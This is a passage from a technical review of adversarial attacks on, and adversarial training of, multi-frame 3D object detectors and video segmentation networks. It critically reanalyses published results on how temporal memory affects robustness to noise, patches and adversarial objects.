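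A gain in robustness from a longer history is convincing only if it exceeds the variation across repeated training runs and repeated attacks. It must also persist when the attack runs for longer, because a four-frame detector may simply be harder to optimise against. Evaluators could check this by adding noise computed for the single-frame detector to all four frames. If that did more damage than the noise computed for the four-frame detector, the original attack was too weak and overstated the detector's robustness. A defence based on history should also withstand an attack that uses a different pattern for each frame.

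## Detectors that carry a memory from frame to frame

An image stops affecting the temporal feature network once it leaves the four-frame window. BEVFormer and similar detectors carry features from one prediction to the next, so an attacked image can keep influencing them long after they have discarded it.

### How a memory can weaken an attack and prolong it

A running average is the simplest memory of this kind. Let *f*ₜ be the features that the detector computes from frame *t*, and *m*ₜ the features that it stores:

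$$m_t = a\,m_{t-1} + (1-a)\,f_t$$

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory survives each update. Suppose an attack shifts the features of a frame by an amount *d*. If the attacker changes only one frame, the memory shifts by (1 − *a*)*d*, and *k* frames later a shift of (1 − *a*)*a*ᵏ*d* remains. If the attacker changes every frame, the shift after *n* frames is (1 − *a*ⁿ)*d*. With *a* = 0.6, the memory shifts by these percentages of *d*:

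| Frames since the attack began | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first frame attacked | 40 | 24 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Every frame attacked | 40 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 98 |

Memory of earlier clean frames cuts the initial damage to 40%, but a sustained attack soon has almost its full effect. A longer memory reduces the initial damage further and slows recovery. With *a* = 0.9, a single attacked frame causes only 10% of the full shift, but after a long attack the detector needs 22 clean frames to remove 90% of the damage, compared with 5 at *a* = 0.6.

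In this model, a sustained attack never does more damage than it would to a detector without a memory. The damage to a real detector could be greater, because a corrupted memory may also change what the detector takes from the current images. This could happen in BEVFormer, which uses its stored grid to compute the new one. The damage could also be smaller, because shifts that point in different directions from frame to frame partly cancel.

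In BEV detectors, the effects of an adversarial object at the roadside probably add up across frames more easily than those of noise that stays on the same camera pixels. These detectors align the old grid with the car's new position, so the object stays in the same place on the map while the noise falls on different patches of ground as the car drives.

Some networks keep a queue of recent features instead of a running average. *SEE NO EVIL* (Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque, 2025) describes such a queue in systems that track objects through a video from a verbal description. The queue holds features from the last *T* frames and drops the oldest at each step, so one corrupted entry can affect the next *T* − 1 frames. This limit is strict only if the network computes each entry from its own frame alone. If new entries also draw on older ones, some of the damage can remain after the corrupted entry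 is gone.

### Clean and attacked histories on nuScenes

Xie and colleagues tested both situations with perturbations computed separately for each input. For BEVDepth4D and BEVDet4D, which use one recent frame as history, they attacked the current frame and left the earlier one clean. BEVFormer updates its memory continuously, so they attacked every frame.

The attacks were PGD noise with a budget of 5, presumably on the 0–255 scale, and patches centred on the objects. Some targeted the class labels, others the position, orientation and speed of the boxes. The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS), in percent, averaged over all these attacks at several strengths.

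| Detector | History | No attack | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | none | 40.57 | 14.93 | 37% |
| BEVDepth4D | clean | 48.44 | 21.44 | 44% |
| BEVDet | none | 37.70 | 10.69 | 28% |
| BEVDet4D | clean | 45.70 | 15.86 | 35% |
| BEVFormer-Small | none | 26.23 | 13.15 | 50% |
| BEVFormer-Small | attacked | 47.86 | 15.93 | 33% |
| BEVFormer-Base | none | 41.28 | 15.85 | 38% |
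| BEVFormer-Base | attacked | 51.76 | 14.45 | 28% |

The shares are approximate, because the clean scores come from the full validation set and the scores under attack come from a small subset called nuScenes-mini. The averages also include some weak attacks. The noise attacks ran for 1 to 50 steps of size 0.1, so a ten-step attack could move a pixel value by at most 1 from its random starting point.

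With a clean earlier frame, BEVDepth4D and BEVDet4D keep a larger share of their scores under attack than the versions without history. Xie and colleagues conclude that clean temporal information significantly reduces the effect of the attack. In absolute terms, however, the detectors with history lose slightly more. BEVDepth4D loses 27.0 points and BEVDepth 25.6, while BEVDet4D loses 29.8 and BEVDet 27.0. History adds about 8 points to both detectors without an attack, but under attack it adds 6.5 points to BEVDepth and 5.2 to BEVDet. Much of the apparent robustness may therefore be the ordinary benefit of an earlier frame, which the attack somewhat reduces.

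Little of this benefit comes from finding more objects. Under attack, using the earlier frame raises mAP from 9.2% to 12.1% for BEVDepth and from 6.3% to 7.7% for BEVDet. Since mAP makes up half of the NDS, this accounts for 1.4 of the 6.5 points that BEVDepth gains in NDS and 0.7 of the 5.2 that BEVDet gains. The rest comes from better estimates for the objects that the detector still finds, which do not help a car avoid a pedestrian it has missed. The main improvement is probably in the velocity estimates, as it is on clean video.

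The results for BEVFormer are harder to interpret. Under attack, the Base version scores 1.4 points lower with memory than without, which Xie and colleagues cite as evidence that errors accumulate. But the Small version scores 2.8 points higher with memory. Even for the Base version, mAP under attack is slightly higher with memory (8.5% against 8.3%), so the whole decline in its score comes from worse estimates of position, velocity and similar properties.

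Another problem is that the BEVFormer versions without memory may have been trained with a memory and then tested without it. Xie and colleagues mark the detectors they retrained, and these versions are not marked. On clean images, removing the memory lowers BEVFormer-Small's NDS from 47.86% to 26.23% and its mAP from 37.0% to 13.2%, whereas in the original BEVFormer experiments the memory added only 6.9 points of NDS. If these versions were not retrained, the comparison is between a normal detector and an impaired one, and it cannot isolate the effect of the memory under attack.

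A measurement inside the network gives better evidence. Xie and colleagues ran BEVFormer on clean video and recorded its stored features. They then repeated the run with an attack on every frame, and again with an attack on frame 11 only, and computed how far the features deviated from the clean run:

| Frame | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame attacked | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
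| Only frame 11 attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

At frame 11, the error is 0.22 if the earlier frames were attacked and 0.16 if they were clean, an increase of more than a third. In the running-average model, this ratio corresponds to *a* = 0.27, a fairly short memory.

The errors rise between frames 1 and 3 and then seem to level off, staying between 0.22 and 0.28, so "accumulation" is a slightly misleading word for the effect. This plateau fits the earlier finding that BEVFormer gains nothing on clean video from training sequences longer than four frames. Xie and colleagues don't define the error measure or give the number of videos. They also don't report what happens in the frames after an attack ends, which would show how long the damage lasts.

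### Patches that stay on their objects

The perturbations in these experiments change completely from frame to frame. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, tested patches whose patterns stay fixed for a whole scene. They attached patches to the surfaces of every object in a nuScenes scene. For every frame, they computed the 3D positions of each patch's corners, projected them onto each camera image, and distorted the pattern to match. A patch on a passing van therefore changes size and tilts as a real poster would, and neighbouring cameras show it from consistent angles.

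The optimisation maximises the detector's average loss over the frames of the scene. Each object in each scene gets its own patch, so the patches are universal only across frames. In a second attack, Zhu and colleagues computed one patch per category for the whole dataset, so all cars carry the same pattern. They pasted these patches flat onto the image at the centre of each object.

The table compares BEVFormer with DETR3D, which has neither a memory nor a BEV grid but extracts image features with the same type of network. The scores are NDS in percent, with patches scaled to 5% of the object's size in the image.

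| Attack | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 47.9 |
| Noise computed for each input, ε = 1/255 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Patch computed for each object in each frame | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| One patch per category | 29.5 | 35.9 |
| Patches fixed for a whole scene | 28.3 | 35.0 |

BEVFormer does worse than DETR3D against per-input attacks and clearly better against both universal ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this reversal to its memory. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so the researchers added a closer comparison of versions with and without history:

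| Detector | One patch per category | Patches fixed for a scene |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (no history) | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| BEVDet4D (one earlier frame) | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| BEVFormer without memory | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| BEVFormer with memory | 35.9 | 35.0 |

Using earlier frames raises the score in all four comparisons, by 3.0 to 5.9 points. This is the most direct evidence so far that earlier frames help against universal perturbations, and they help even though the patches appear throughout a scene, which leaves the detector no clean frames to draw on.

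We need clean scores to tell how much of this is robustness, and Zhu and colleagues don't give them for BEVDet4D or for BEVFormer without memory. If BEVDet4D's clean score is the 45.7% that Xie and colleagues measured, it would keep 47% of that score under the category patches and 38% under the scene patches, a modest gain over BEVDet's 41% and 34%. If removing BEVFormer's memory lowers its clean score by 6.9 points, as in the original experiments, the version without memory would keep 80% and 74% of its clean score, compared with 75% and 73% for the version with memory. On this estimate, memory helps BEVFormer under attack only because it improves detection in general.

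Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the history may interfere with the gradients that the attacker averages over the dataset, making a universal patch harder to compute. This explanation calls for caution because they don't describe passing gradients back through the stored features, and an attacker who did so might find a stronger patch.

### An object beside the road

An attacker can rarely put a patch on every car in a street. In *SABER*, Li and colleagues instead place an adversarial object next to the vehicles. They start from a grey cylinder two metres tall and optimise its colours and shape, moving no point on its surface by more than 10 centimetres. They use the same object in all scenes.

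The training objective has three parts. It lowers the detector's confidence where the real vehicles are, pushes the predicted boxes away from the true ones, and makes the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features of the attacked scene as different as possible from those of the clean scene. The last part is meant to cause false detections elsewhere in the scene.

A renderer draws the object from the correct angle in every camera and hides any part of it that is behind other traffic. According to the supplement by Li and colleagues, the object's position is set from the current frame and stays fixed in the earlier ones, so the detector's history also contains the object. The control is an ordinary grey cylinder in the same places, because any object beside a car hides part of the car. NDS and mAP are in percent. The last column gives the drop in the number of vehicles detected compared with the grey cylinder.

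| Detector | NDS: grey | NDS: adversarial | mAP: grey | mAP: adversarial | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 36.82 | 26.68 | 27.54 | 15.97 | 51.5% |
| BEVDet4D | 42.68 | 33.55 | 28.83 | 18.38 | 50.1% |
| BEVFormer | 46.54 | 33.98 | 35.20 | 20.97 | 32.2% |

BEVDet and BEVDet4D are the fairest pair to compare because they share the same image network and resolution. BEVDet4D, which also uses an earlier frame, loses 9.1 points of NDS and 10.5 points of mAP, compared with 10.1 and 11.6 for BEVDet. The two lose almost the same share of vehicles, and if a detection counts only when the boxes overlap by 70%, BEVDet4D does slightly worse, losing 58.6% against 55.5%. One earlier frame that contains the object therefore hardly protects the detector. BEVFormer loses fewer vehicles than the other two but more points of NDS, and it also uses a larger network and larger images.

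Li and colleagues also tested each detector with the object computed for the other, this time without hiding the parts behind other traffic. The object computed for BEVDet lowers BEVDet4D's NDS by 9.3 points, while the one computed for BEVDet4D lowers it by 14.0. Testing BEVDet4D only with an attack made for its single-frame relative would therefore reveal two thirds of the damage. Perturbations normally lose some of their effect on another network, but the loss is smaller in the opposite direction, where BEVDet4D's object does 86% as much damage to BEVDet as BEVDet's own object. The larger gap on BEVDet4D would be expected if part of a successful attack on it works through the history, though two detectors are too few to be sure.

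These scores come from tests that used 15 copies of an adversarial cylinder, each placed 10 centimetres from the rear corner of a vehicle. A single copy at a random spot 7 to 27 metres from the camera car lowered BEVDet's mAP from 30.0% to 24.3%, and ten copies lowered it from 21.5% to 3.4%. Li and colleagues also printed an object and photographed it beside real cars. It shifted bounding boxes and produced false ones, but this test used BEVDet, so it doesn't show how a detector with memory would respond.

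### Sending the attack through the memory

None of these experiments separates the attack's effect through the current image from its effect through the stored past. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this for BEVFormer in *AdvMTO*. They recolour a traffic cone so that the detector fails to detect it, computing one colouring for each detector and using it in all scenes. In the current frame, the cone stands 6.5 metres ahead of the car. In the 17 to 22 frames of history, it stays at the same place on the road, and they draw it in the front camera's images at the right distance and angle for each frame.

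The target score is the highest confidence among the traffic cones that the detector reports within one metre of the true position, or zero if it reports none there. The attack succeeds if the score drops below 0.3. An ordinary cone scores 0.793 on average.

The attacker wants to know how a change in the cone's colours *c* affects the loss *L*. The colours appear in the current image *x*ₜ, and also in the memory *h*, which BEVFormer computed from earlier images of the same cone:

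$$\frac{dL}{dc} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{dx_t}{dc} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{dc}$$

A simple attack drops the second term and treats the memory as fixed. The full attack follows the gradient back through every memory update to the first frame. Cui and colleagues optimised a cone with each attack, and the past frames contained the adversarial cone both times. They then tested each cone twice with the same current image, once with past frames showing the cone in its ordinary colours and once with past frames showing the adversarial cone.

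| Gradient used to compute the cone | Ordinary cone in past frames | Adversarial cone in past frames |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.229 | 0.125 |
| Current image and memory | 0.239 | 0.103 |

For the cone computed with the full gradient, recolouring it in the past frames as well as the current one lowers the target score from 0.239 to 0.103 and raises the number of successes from 129 to 155 out of 181. The current image is the same in both cases, so the whole difference must come through the memory. A memory of the ordinary cone therefore helps BEVFormer recognise the recoloured one, but only a little, because the current image accounts for about four fifths of the total reduction from 0.793 to 0.103.

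When the detector's memory comes from attacked frames, a cone optimised with gradients through the memory gives a target score 18% lower than a cone optimised without them. This difference is small but probably real, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The first cone succeeds 155 times and the second 152, a gap that could easily be chance. When the memory comes from clean frames, the second cone does slightly better. Optimising through the memory apparently produces a pattern that depends on the earlier frames also being attacked.

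Cui and colleagues tested one cone design, which they inserted digitally into recorded images. They tried 450 placements and kept the 181 where all three detectors in their study recognised the ordinary cone. Their method draws the cone without checking whether anything stands in front of it, and the cone appears in only one of the six cameras. The attack also weakens with distance. In a separate test, with a cone trained for several viewing angles, the target score rose from 0.07 at 6.5 metres to 0.60 at 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 6.5 metres in half a second, so a cone that vanishes only at that distance would usually vanish too late to matter. These limits do not weaken the finding that attacks on earlier frames affect detection in the current one, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often a real cone would fool a real car.

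### Noise aimed at a permanent memory

The strongest effect of a memory appears in a different task, video segmentation. The universal pattern by Shen and colleagues cut SAM3's score on DAVIS17 from 92.2 to 8.4, while the best earlier attack cut it to 55.4. Both attacks use the same budget and training data, and both add noise to every frame. They differ mainly in what they are optimised to damage.

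Shen and colleagues trained one pattern against the features stored from the first frame, one against the features that SAM3 computes from its memory in later frames, and one against both. They then added each pattern to different parts of the video:

| Pattern trained on | Noise in first frame only | Noise in later frames only | Noise in all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
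| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

Noise in a single frame can ruin SAM3's results for a whole video. With the combined pattern in only the first frame, SAM3 scores 23.3, although every later frame is clean. It never deletes what it stored from the first frame, so the damage does not fade as it would in a running average. Even with a clean record in memory of what the object looks like, SAM3 scores only 9.6 if the noise starts in the second frame. A clean past seemed to help BEVDepth4D and BEVDet4D somewhat, but the attacker changed only the current frame in those tests, whereas the noise in the SAM3 test continues and fills the rest of the memory.

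The pattern trained on later frames does less damage when the noise is also added to the first frame, with a score of 28.9 instead of 13.6, possibly because the stored features then contain the same noise as the later ones and are easier to match. Adding noise to more frames does not always strengthen an attack, so a test that always perturbs every frame could miss the worst case.

Simple ways of discarding memory don't help much. SAM2.1, an earlier version of the network, scores 89.0 without an attack and 12.1 with one. When Shen and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the memory at each frame, apart from the permanent first entry, the score under attack rose only to 18.2. Three published methods for choosing which frames to keep scored between 15.8 and 20.7. If every frame carries the noise, the remaining entries are as corrupted as the deleted ones.

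These numbers don't apply to object detectors. SAM3 learns which object to follow from the first frame and depends on its memory to find it again, whereas BEVFormer detects cars and pedestrians afresh in each frame and would still work without memory, though less well. DAVIS17 is also a favourable case for the attack. On MOSEv2, a harder collection of videos, SAM3 scores 60.3 without an attack, 30.4 under the best earlier attack and 24.6 under the new one. The gap between an attack that targets the memory and one that doesn't can therefore range from a few points to almost fifty.

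### Testing a detector that remembers

An evaluator who ignores the memory can therefore overestimate robustness. Xie and colleagues describe an attack on BEVFormer, tested on nuScenes, in which the noise in each frame is chosen to maximise the loss for that frame's own predictions. The noise also damages the memory, but the objective does not include its effect on later frames. BEVFormer-Base's score of 14.45% under this attack is thus an upper limit on its score against the best attack with the same budget.

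How the evaluator builds the history matters as well. Cui and colleagues show this with BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera images with the current and nine earlier scans from a laser scanner. They inserted an adversarial cone, altered in both colour and shape, in three ways:

| Cone in the laser history | Target score: ordinary cone | Target score: adversarial cone | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
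| Current scan only | 0.327 | 0.191 | 77.9% |
| Current scan copied into the earlier ones | 0.395 | 0.246 | 58.6% |
| Simulated separately for each scan | 0.443 | 0.180 | 82.3% |

The third method is the realistic one because the scanner records the cone from a different position each time. Copying the current scan is easier but makes the attack look much weaker, with a success rate of 58.6% instead of 82.3%. Leaving the cone out of past scans gives nearly the right final score for the wrong reason, because the detector is already less confident about an ordinary cone that is missing from those scans. Reporting only the drop caused by the attack would therefore give 0.136 instead of 0.263.

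The attacks by Pavlitskaya and colleagues on the temporal feature network are less exposed to this problem. The gradient reaches all four input images directly, so the attack accounts for all the past frames the detector uses. The network's low scores are therefore easier to trust than the higher scores of detectors with a memory. To measure detectors with a memory properly, an evaluator would have to compute the perturbation through the memory updates, apply it to continuous video, and then remove it and count the frames until the detector recovers. Of the studies of BEV detectors described here, only the one by Cui and colleagues reports computing the perturbation through the memory updates, and none reports how long the detector takes to recover.

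## How multi-step adversarial training is done, and why cheaper versions failed

Four frames of history do not stop universal noise or patches, so Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried to harden the temporal feature network through adversarial training. The detector trains on perturbed sequences and has to output the correct boxes anyway. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

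The inner maximum is the per-input attack, which searches for the worst perturbation of each input at the current weights θ. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting inputs. If training brought the inner maximum close to zero for an input, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on that input. A low training loss does not prove this, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

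Adversarial training holds the perturbation fixed while updating the weights, even though each update changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. Real networks are not quite smooth and PGD does not find the exact worst case, but in their experiments the loss on perturbed images fell steadily.

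Pavlitskaya and colleagues depart from this scheme because they want to train against attacks that hide objects. Their problem is roughly

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i^*,\,y_i),\qquad \delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,\varnothing)$$

The attack now lowers the loss for the empty label, while training lowers the loss for the true boxes. Danskin's theorem no longer applies because the attack and training optimize different losses. The guarantee is also narrower, since even a perfect solution would protect only against attacks that hide objects, not those that make the detector report false ones.

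### Five updates of the noise, one of the weights

One training step with noise looks roughly like this:

```
take a batch of four-frame sequences x with true boxes y
δ ← starting values, one mask per sequence
repeat 5 times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, ∅) with respect to δ
    δ ← δ − Adam step computed from g
    δ ← clip every value to between −ε and +ε
h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
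θ ← θ − training step computed from h
```

The weights stay fixed during the five attack updates. Pavlitskaya and colleagues state that all four frames of a sequence share one mask during training. They discard the masks after the weight update and use new ones for the next batch.

Noise can't grow much in five updates unless the learning rate is high. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a common Adam learning rate of 0.001, five updates would change a value by only about 1.3/255. To reach a budget of 5/255, each update has to be about four times as large. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that they "drastically increased" the learning rate, but they don't give its value.

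Each attack update takes one forward and one backward pass through the detector, and so does the weight update. A 5-PGD training step therefore takes six of each, compared with one in ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) likewise state in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with *K* attack steps takes roughly *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that training took five times as long, not the six times that the rule predicts. The discrepancy is probably harmless, because Shafahi and colleagues found a similar one when they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Two attack steps took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and seven took 6.4 times as long, although the rule predicts 3 and 8. Reducing six by the same proportion gives about five. One likely reason is that an attack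 update doesn't need the gradients for the weights, and computing those is a good part of a normal backward pass.

On nuScenes, 100 epochs of ordinary training pass 5.2 million sequences through the detector, while 100 epochs of 5-PGD training pass 31 million.

### Why the training noise is not universal

The detector has to withstand universal noise, but repeating a universal attack after every weight update during adversarial training is infeasible. One such attack on nuScenes takes 2.6 million passes, half as many as the detector's original training.

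Pavlitskaya and colleagues instead compute the noise separately for each input sequence, citing *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* for the claim that this also protects against universal attacks. Per-input attacks do at least as much damage on average as a universal one, so this training lowers an upper bound on the loss under universal noise.

The argument holds only if the training attack comes close to the worst case and both attacks draw from the same set of perturbations. The first condition is hard to meet in five steps, given that the universal attack runs for 100 epochs. The second fails if training uses one mask for all four frames but the attacker uses a different mask in each.

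The approach works well on small images. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in several ways with universal noise of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean images | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Noise for each image, one step | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Noise for each image, seven steps | 87.3 | 86.1 |
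| Universal noise | 93.5 | 91.8 |

Seven-step training lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images by eight points, and universal noise then lowers it by only about one more. The classifier has learned to resist perturbations that a universal attacker could not use.

The last row comes from a method that avoids running universal attacks repeatedly. Shafahi and colleagues keep one perturbation throughout training. For each batch, they update the weights on images with this perturbation, then move the perturbation one signed step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss. The attack therefore improves alongside the network. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A faster variant computes both gradients in the same backward pass, which adds almost no computation to ordinary training, and reaches 86.1% accuracy under universal noise.

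"Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training" questions whether a perturbation that changes so slowly can adapt as the model's weights change. As a compromise, it divides each batch into groups, called heaps, and computes one perturbation per heap with a few PGD steps. A batch of 128 images split into heaps of 64, for example, has two perturbations. Larger heaps make each perturbation more like a universal one, so the training loss becomes a tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss under a universal perturbation. The method takes the same amount of compute as per-input training.

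The most relevant test used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The attacker tried to make the network output a completely different street scene. The table gives the smallest budget, on the 0–255 scale, at which the attack succeeded.

| Training | Noise for each image | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Noise for each image | 11 | 62.5 |
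| Shared noise | 5.9 | 111.7 |

The two hardened networks perform about equally well on clean images, so the comparison is fair. Shared training nearly doubles the budget a universal attacker needs, but halves the budget needed to attack a single image. The paper's explanation is that noise made for one image can erase its edges and other details, while universal noise can only add structure, because the attacker doesn't know what it will cover. A network trained on shared noise mostly learns to ignore added structure.

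On this evidence, Pavlitskaya and colleagues chose a defence that works against universal noise but is not the most efficient. They describe both alternatives but don't test them. It is also unclear whether the sequences in a batch share one noise mask, because they write that they generate the noise "for each input sequence" but also that it is meant to fool the current batch. If the sequences do share a mask, the method would be a form of shared training. The batch size would show how much this matters, but they don't give it.

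### Methods that reuse gradients

Two published methods speed up multi-step training by reusing computation. The first is free adversarial training, from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, which computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one backward pass and updates both at once. To let the perturbation develop, it trains on the same batch *m* times in a row and divides the number of epochs by *m*. With *m* = 8 on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. The resulting classifier correctly labeled 46.8% of images under a 20-step attack, slightly more than the 45.8% after PGD training.

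*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the second method, YOPO. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is a product of two factors. The first is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, which needs a pass through the whole network. The second is the gradient of that output with respect to the pixels, which needs only the first layer. YOPO computes the first factor once, holds it fixed for several updates of the perturbation, and then recomputes it. If it does this every two updates, ten updates take five full passes instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues report that YOPO trains four to five times faster than PGD, with similar accuracy. Pavlitskaya and colleagues mistakenly write that YOPO holds the gradients of the early layers fixed.

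They rule out both methods because each requires the attack and the training to use the same loss. Their first noise attack had raised the training loss and made the detector report objects that weren't there, and free training would have produced the same kind of noise.

The objection is sound for free training as published, but it does not rule out every way to reduce computation. The two losses differ only after the detector's last layer, so one forward pass could serve two backward passes, one for each loss. The objection is even weaker for YOPO, because one could compute the factor that takes the most computation from the empty-label loss, update the noise several times through the first layer, and then make a separate pass for the weights. Pavlitskaya and colleagues themselves suggest adapting such methods in future work.

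The objection may not apply to patches. The universal patches appear to have been made by raising the detector's ordinary loss, so training against them could use one backward pass to update both the patch and the detector's weights. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later did this for image detectors, using the detector's own training loss for the attack.

### Training on ready-made patches

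Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried two kinds of training that need less computation on the two-class nuScenes detector. In one, they computed a pool of universal patches against the undefended detector and then trained a new detector, adding a random patch from the pool in half of the training steps. In the other, they used one attack step instead of five. They then attacked each trained detector with newly computed perturbations. The scores are mAP in percent.

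| Training | No attack | New patch | New noise, ε = 5/255 | New noise, ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.55 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Ready-made patches | 27.24 | 9.13 | 6.01 | 0.48 |
| Noise from one attack step | 27.51 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Training on ready-made patches helps somewhat. The detector keeps a third of its clean score under a new patch, which is about half of what 5-PGD training with patches preserves. The method is limited because the pool of patches never changes. The detector learns to resist patches that exploit the old detector's weaknesses, but the attacker then looks for weaknesses in the new one.

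Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, found a much larger gap between results on patches used in training and results on new ones. They trained an image detector from the YOLOv5 family on an equal mix of clean images and images with patches from a ready-made set of 50. The share of objects that the attack hid fell from 62% to 16% for patches used in training, but only to 59% for new ones. The 16% may be too low, because the detector scored far higher on those patched images than on ordinary clean images, which suggests that it had seen the test images before. The 59% matters more to a defender, and it is barely an improvement. The patches covered a quarter or more of the image, compared with 1% on nuScenes, which may explain why Pavlitskaya and colleagues had more success.

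Classifiers have the same problem. The paper on shared adversarial training compared its method with two older defences that train on stored universal perturbations. Both gave a worse balance of accuracy and robustness than per-input training, which the paper tentatively attributes to the networks overfitting to the stored patterns.

Training with ready-made patches also takes more computation than it seems to. Pavlitskaya and colleagues say that it takes about as long as ordinary training, but that excludes the time needed to compute the pool of patches. Computing one universal patch on nuScenes takes half as many passes as training a detector, so a pool of ten, plus the training itself, would need as many passes as 5-PGD training. They don't give the size of their pool, and they may have reused some patches from earlier experiments.

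### One attack step instead of five

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) introduced the one-step method, R-FGSM. It starts each perturbation at a random point within the budget, takes one large step in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result and updates the weights. This needs two forward and backward passes per batch instead of six. Wong and colleagues concluded that a defender doesn't need strong attacks during training, as long as the final test uses them.

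On nuScenes, the method gave no protection against the kind of perturbation it was meant for. Under noise of 5/255, the defended detector's mAP was 0.24%, compared with 0.74% for the undefended detector. Both scores are so close to zero that the difference hardly matters.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues attribute the failure to catastrophic overfitting, a term from Wong and colleagues. During one-step training, a network can learn to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. Suppose the loss rises as one pixel value changes, peaks at half the budget, and falls to almost nothing at the full budget, ε. A single step of size ε from the original image skips the peak and lands where the loss is low, so the attack appears harmless and training does not remove the peak. PGD finds the peak because it takes smaller steps.

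A random starting point helps because some of the steps then end near the peak. From −0.4ε, for example, a step of size ε leads to 0.6ε. If the step is 2ε, however, every starting point leads to an edge of the budget, and the peak is invisible again. The experiments of Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. They trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD from ten starting points (accuracy in percent):

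| Start | Step size | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, since the failed classifiers do as well on clean images as the successful ones. The nuScenes detector likewise had almost the same clean mAP as the undefended one. The failure shows up as a sudden drop to zero in accuracy under PGD, even on the training data. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest running PGD on a small batch from time to time and stopping training when the accuracy collapses. This only partly fixed the two failed runs in the table. Their accuracy under PGD rose to 39% and 40%, but stopping early left clean accuracy at 71%.

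Pavlitskaya and colleagues cite a later study, from 2020, in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion dispute whether the random start prevents catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues had already noted that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can also trigger this overfitting. They showed that the method worked on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, but the nuScenes experiment used a slightly larger budget.

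Catastrophic overfitting is a plausible explanation for the detector's failure, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't confirm it. They don't report the step size, the accuracy under PGD during training, or which loss the one-step attack used. If the attack raised the detector's ordinary loss, the training noise would mostly have made the detector report objects that weren't there, and the detector would have trained little against noise that hides real ones. Attacking the finished detector with one-step noise aimed at hiding objects would help to tell the two explanations apart. A detector that withstands this noise but fails against PGD has overfitted, whereas one that fails against both never learned the defence.

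Training with two or three PGD steps might have given the nuScenes detector much of the protection of five steps in half the training time, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested only one and five. In CIFAR-100 experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, two-step training took 40% as long as seven-step training. Under a 100-step attack, the two-step model reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 22.5% for the seven-step model and 0% for an ordinarily trained one.

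## How much accuracy adversarial training restores, and against which attacks

Only 5-PGD training, among the methods Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried, let a detector keep most of its accuracy under attack. They trained all four temporal feature networks this way, once against patches and once against noise of 5/255, and on KITTI also against noise of 10/255. They then computed new universal perturbations against the trained networks. The table gives AP for cars or mAP, in percent.

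| Detector | Training | No attack | Patch | Noise, 5/255 | Noise, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars only | Ordinary | 74.82 | 13.62 | 34.73 | 2.08 |
| | Patches | 66.47 | 52.18 | 24.46 | 23.07 |
| | Noise, 5/255 | 62.77 | 42.82 | 61.52 | 61.75 |
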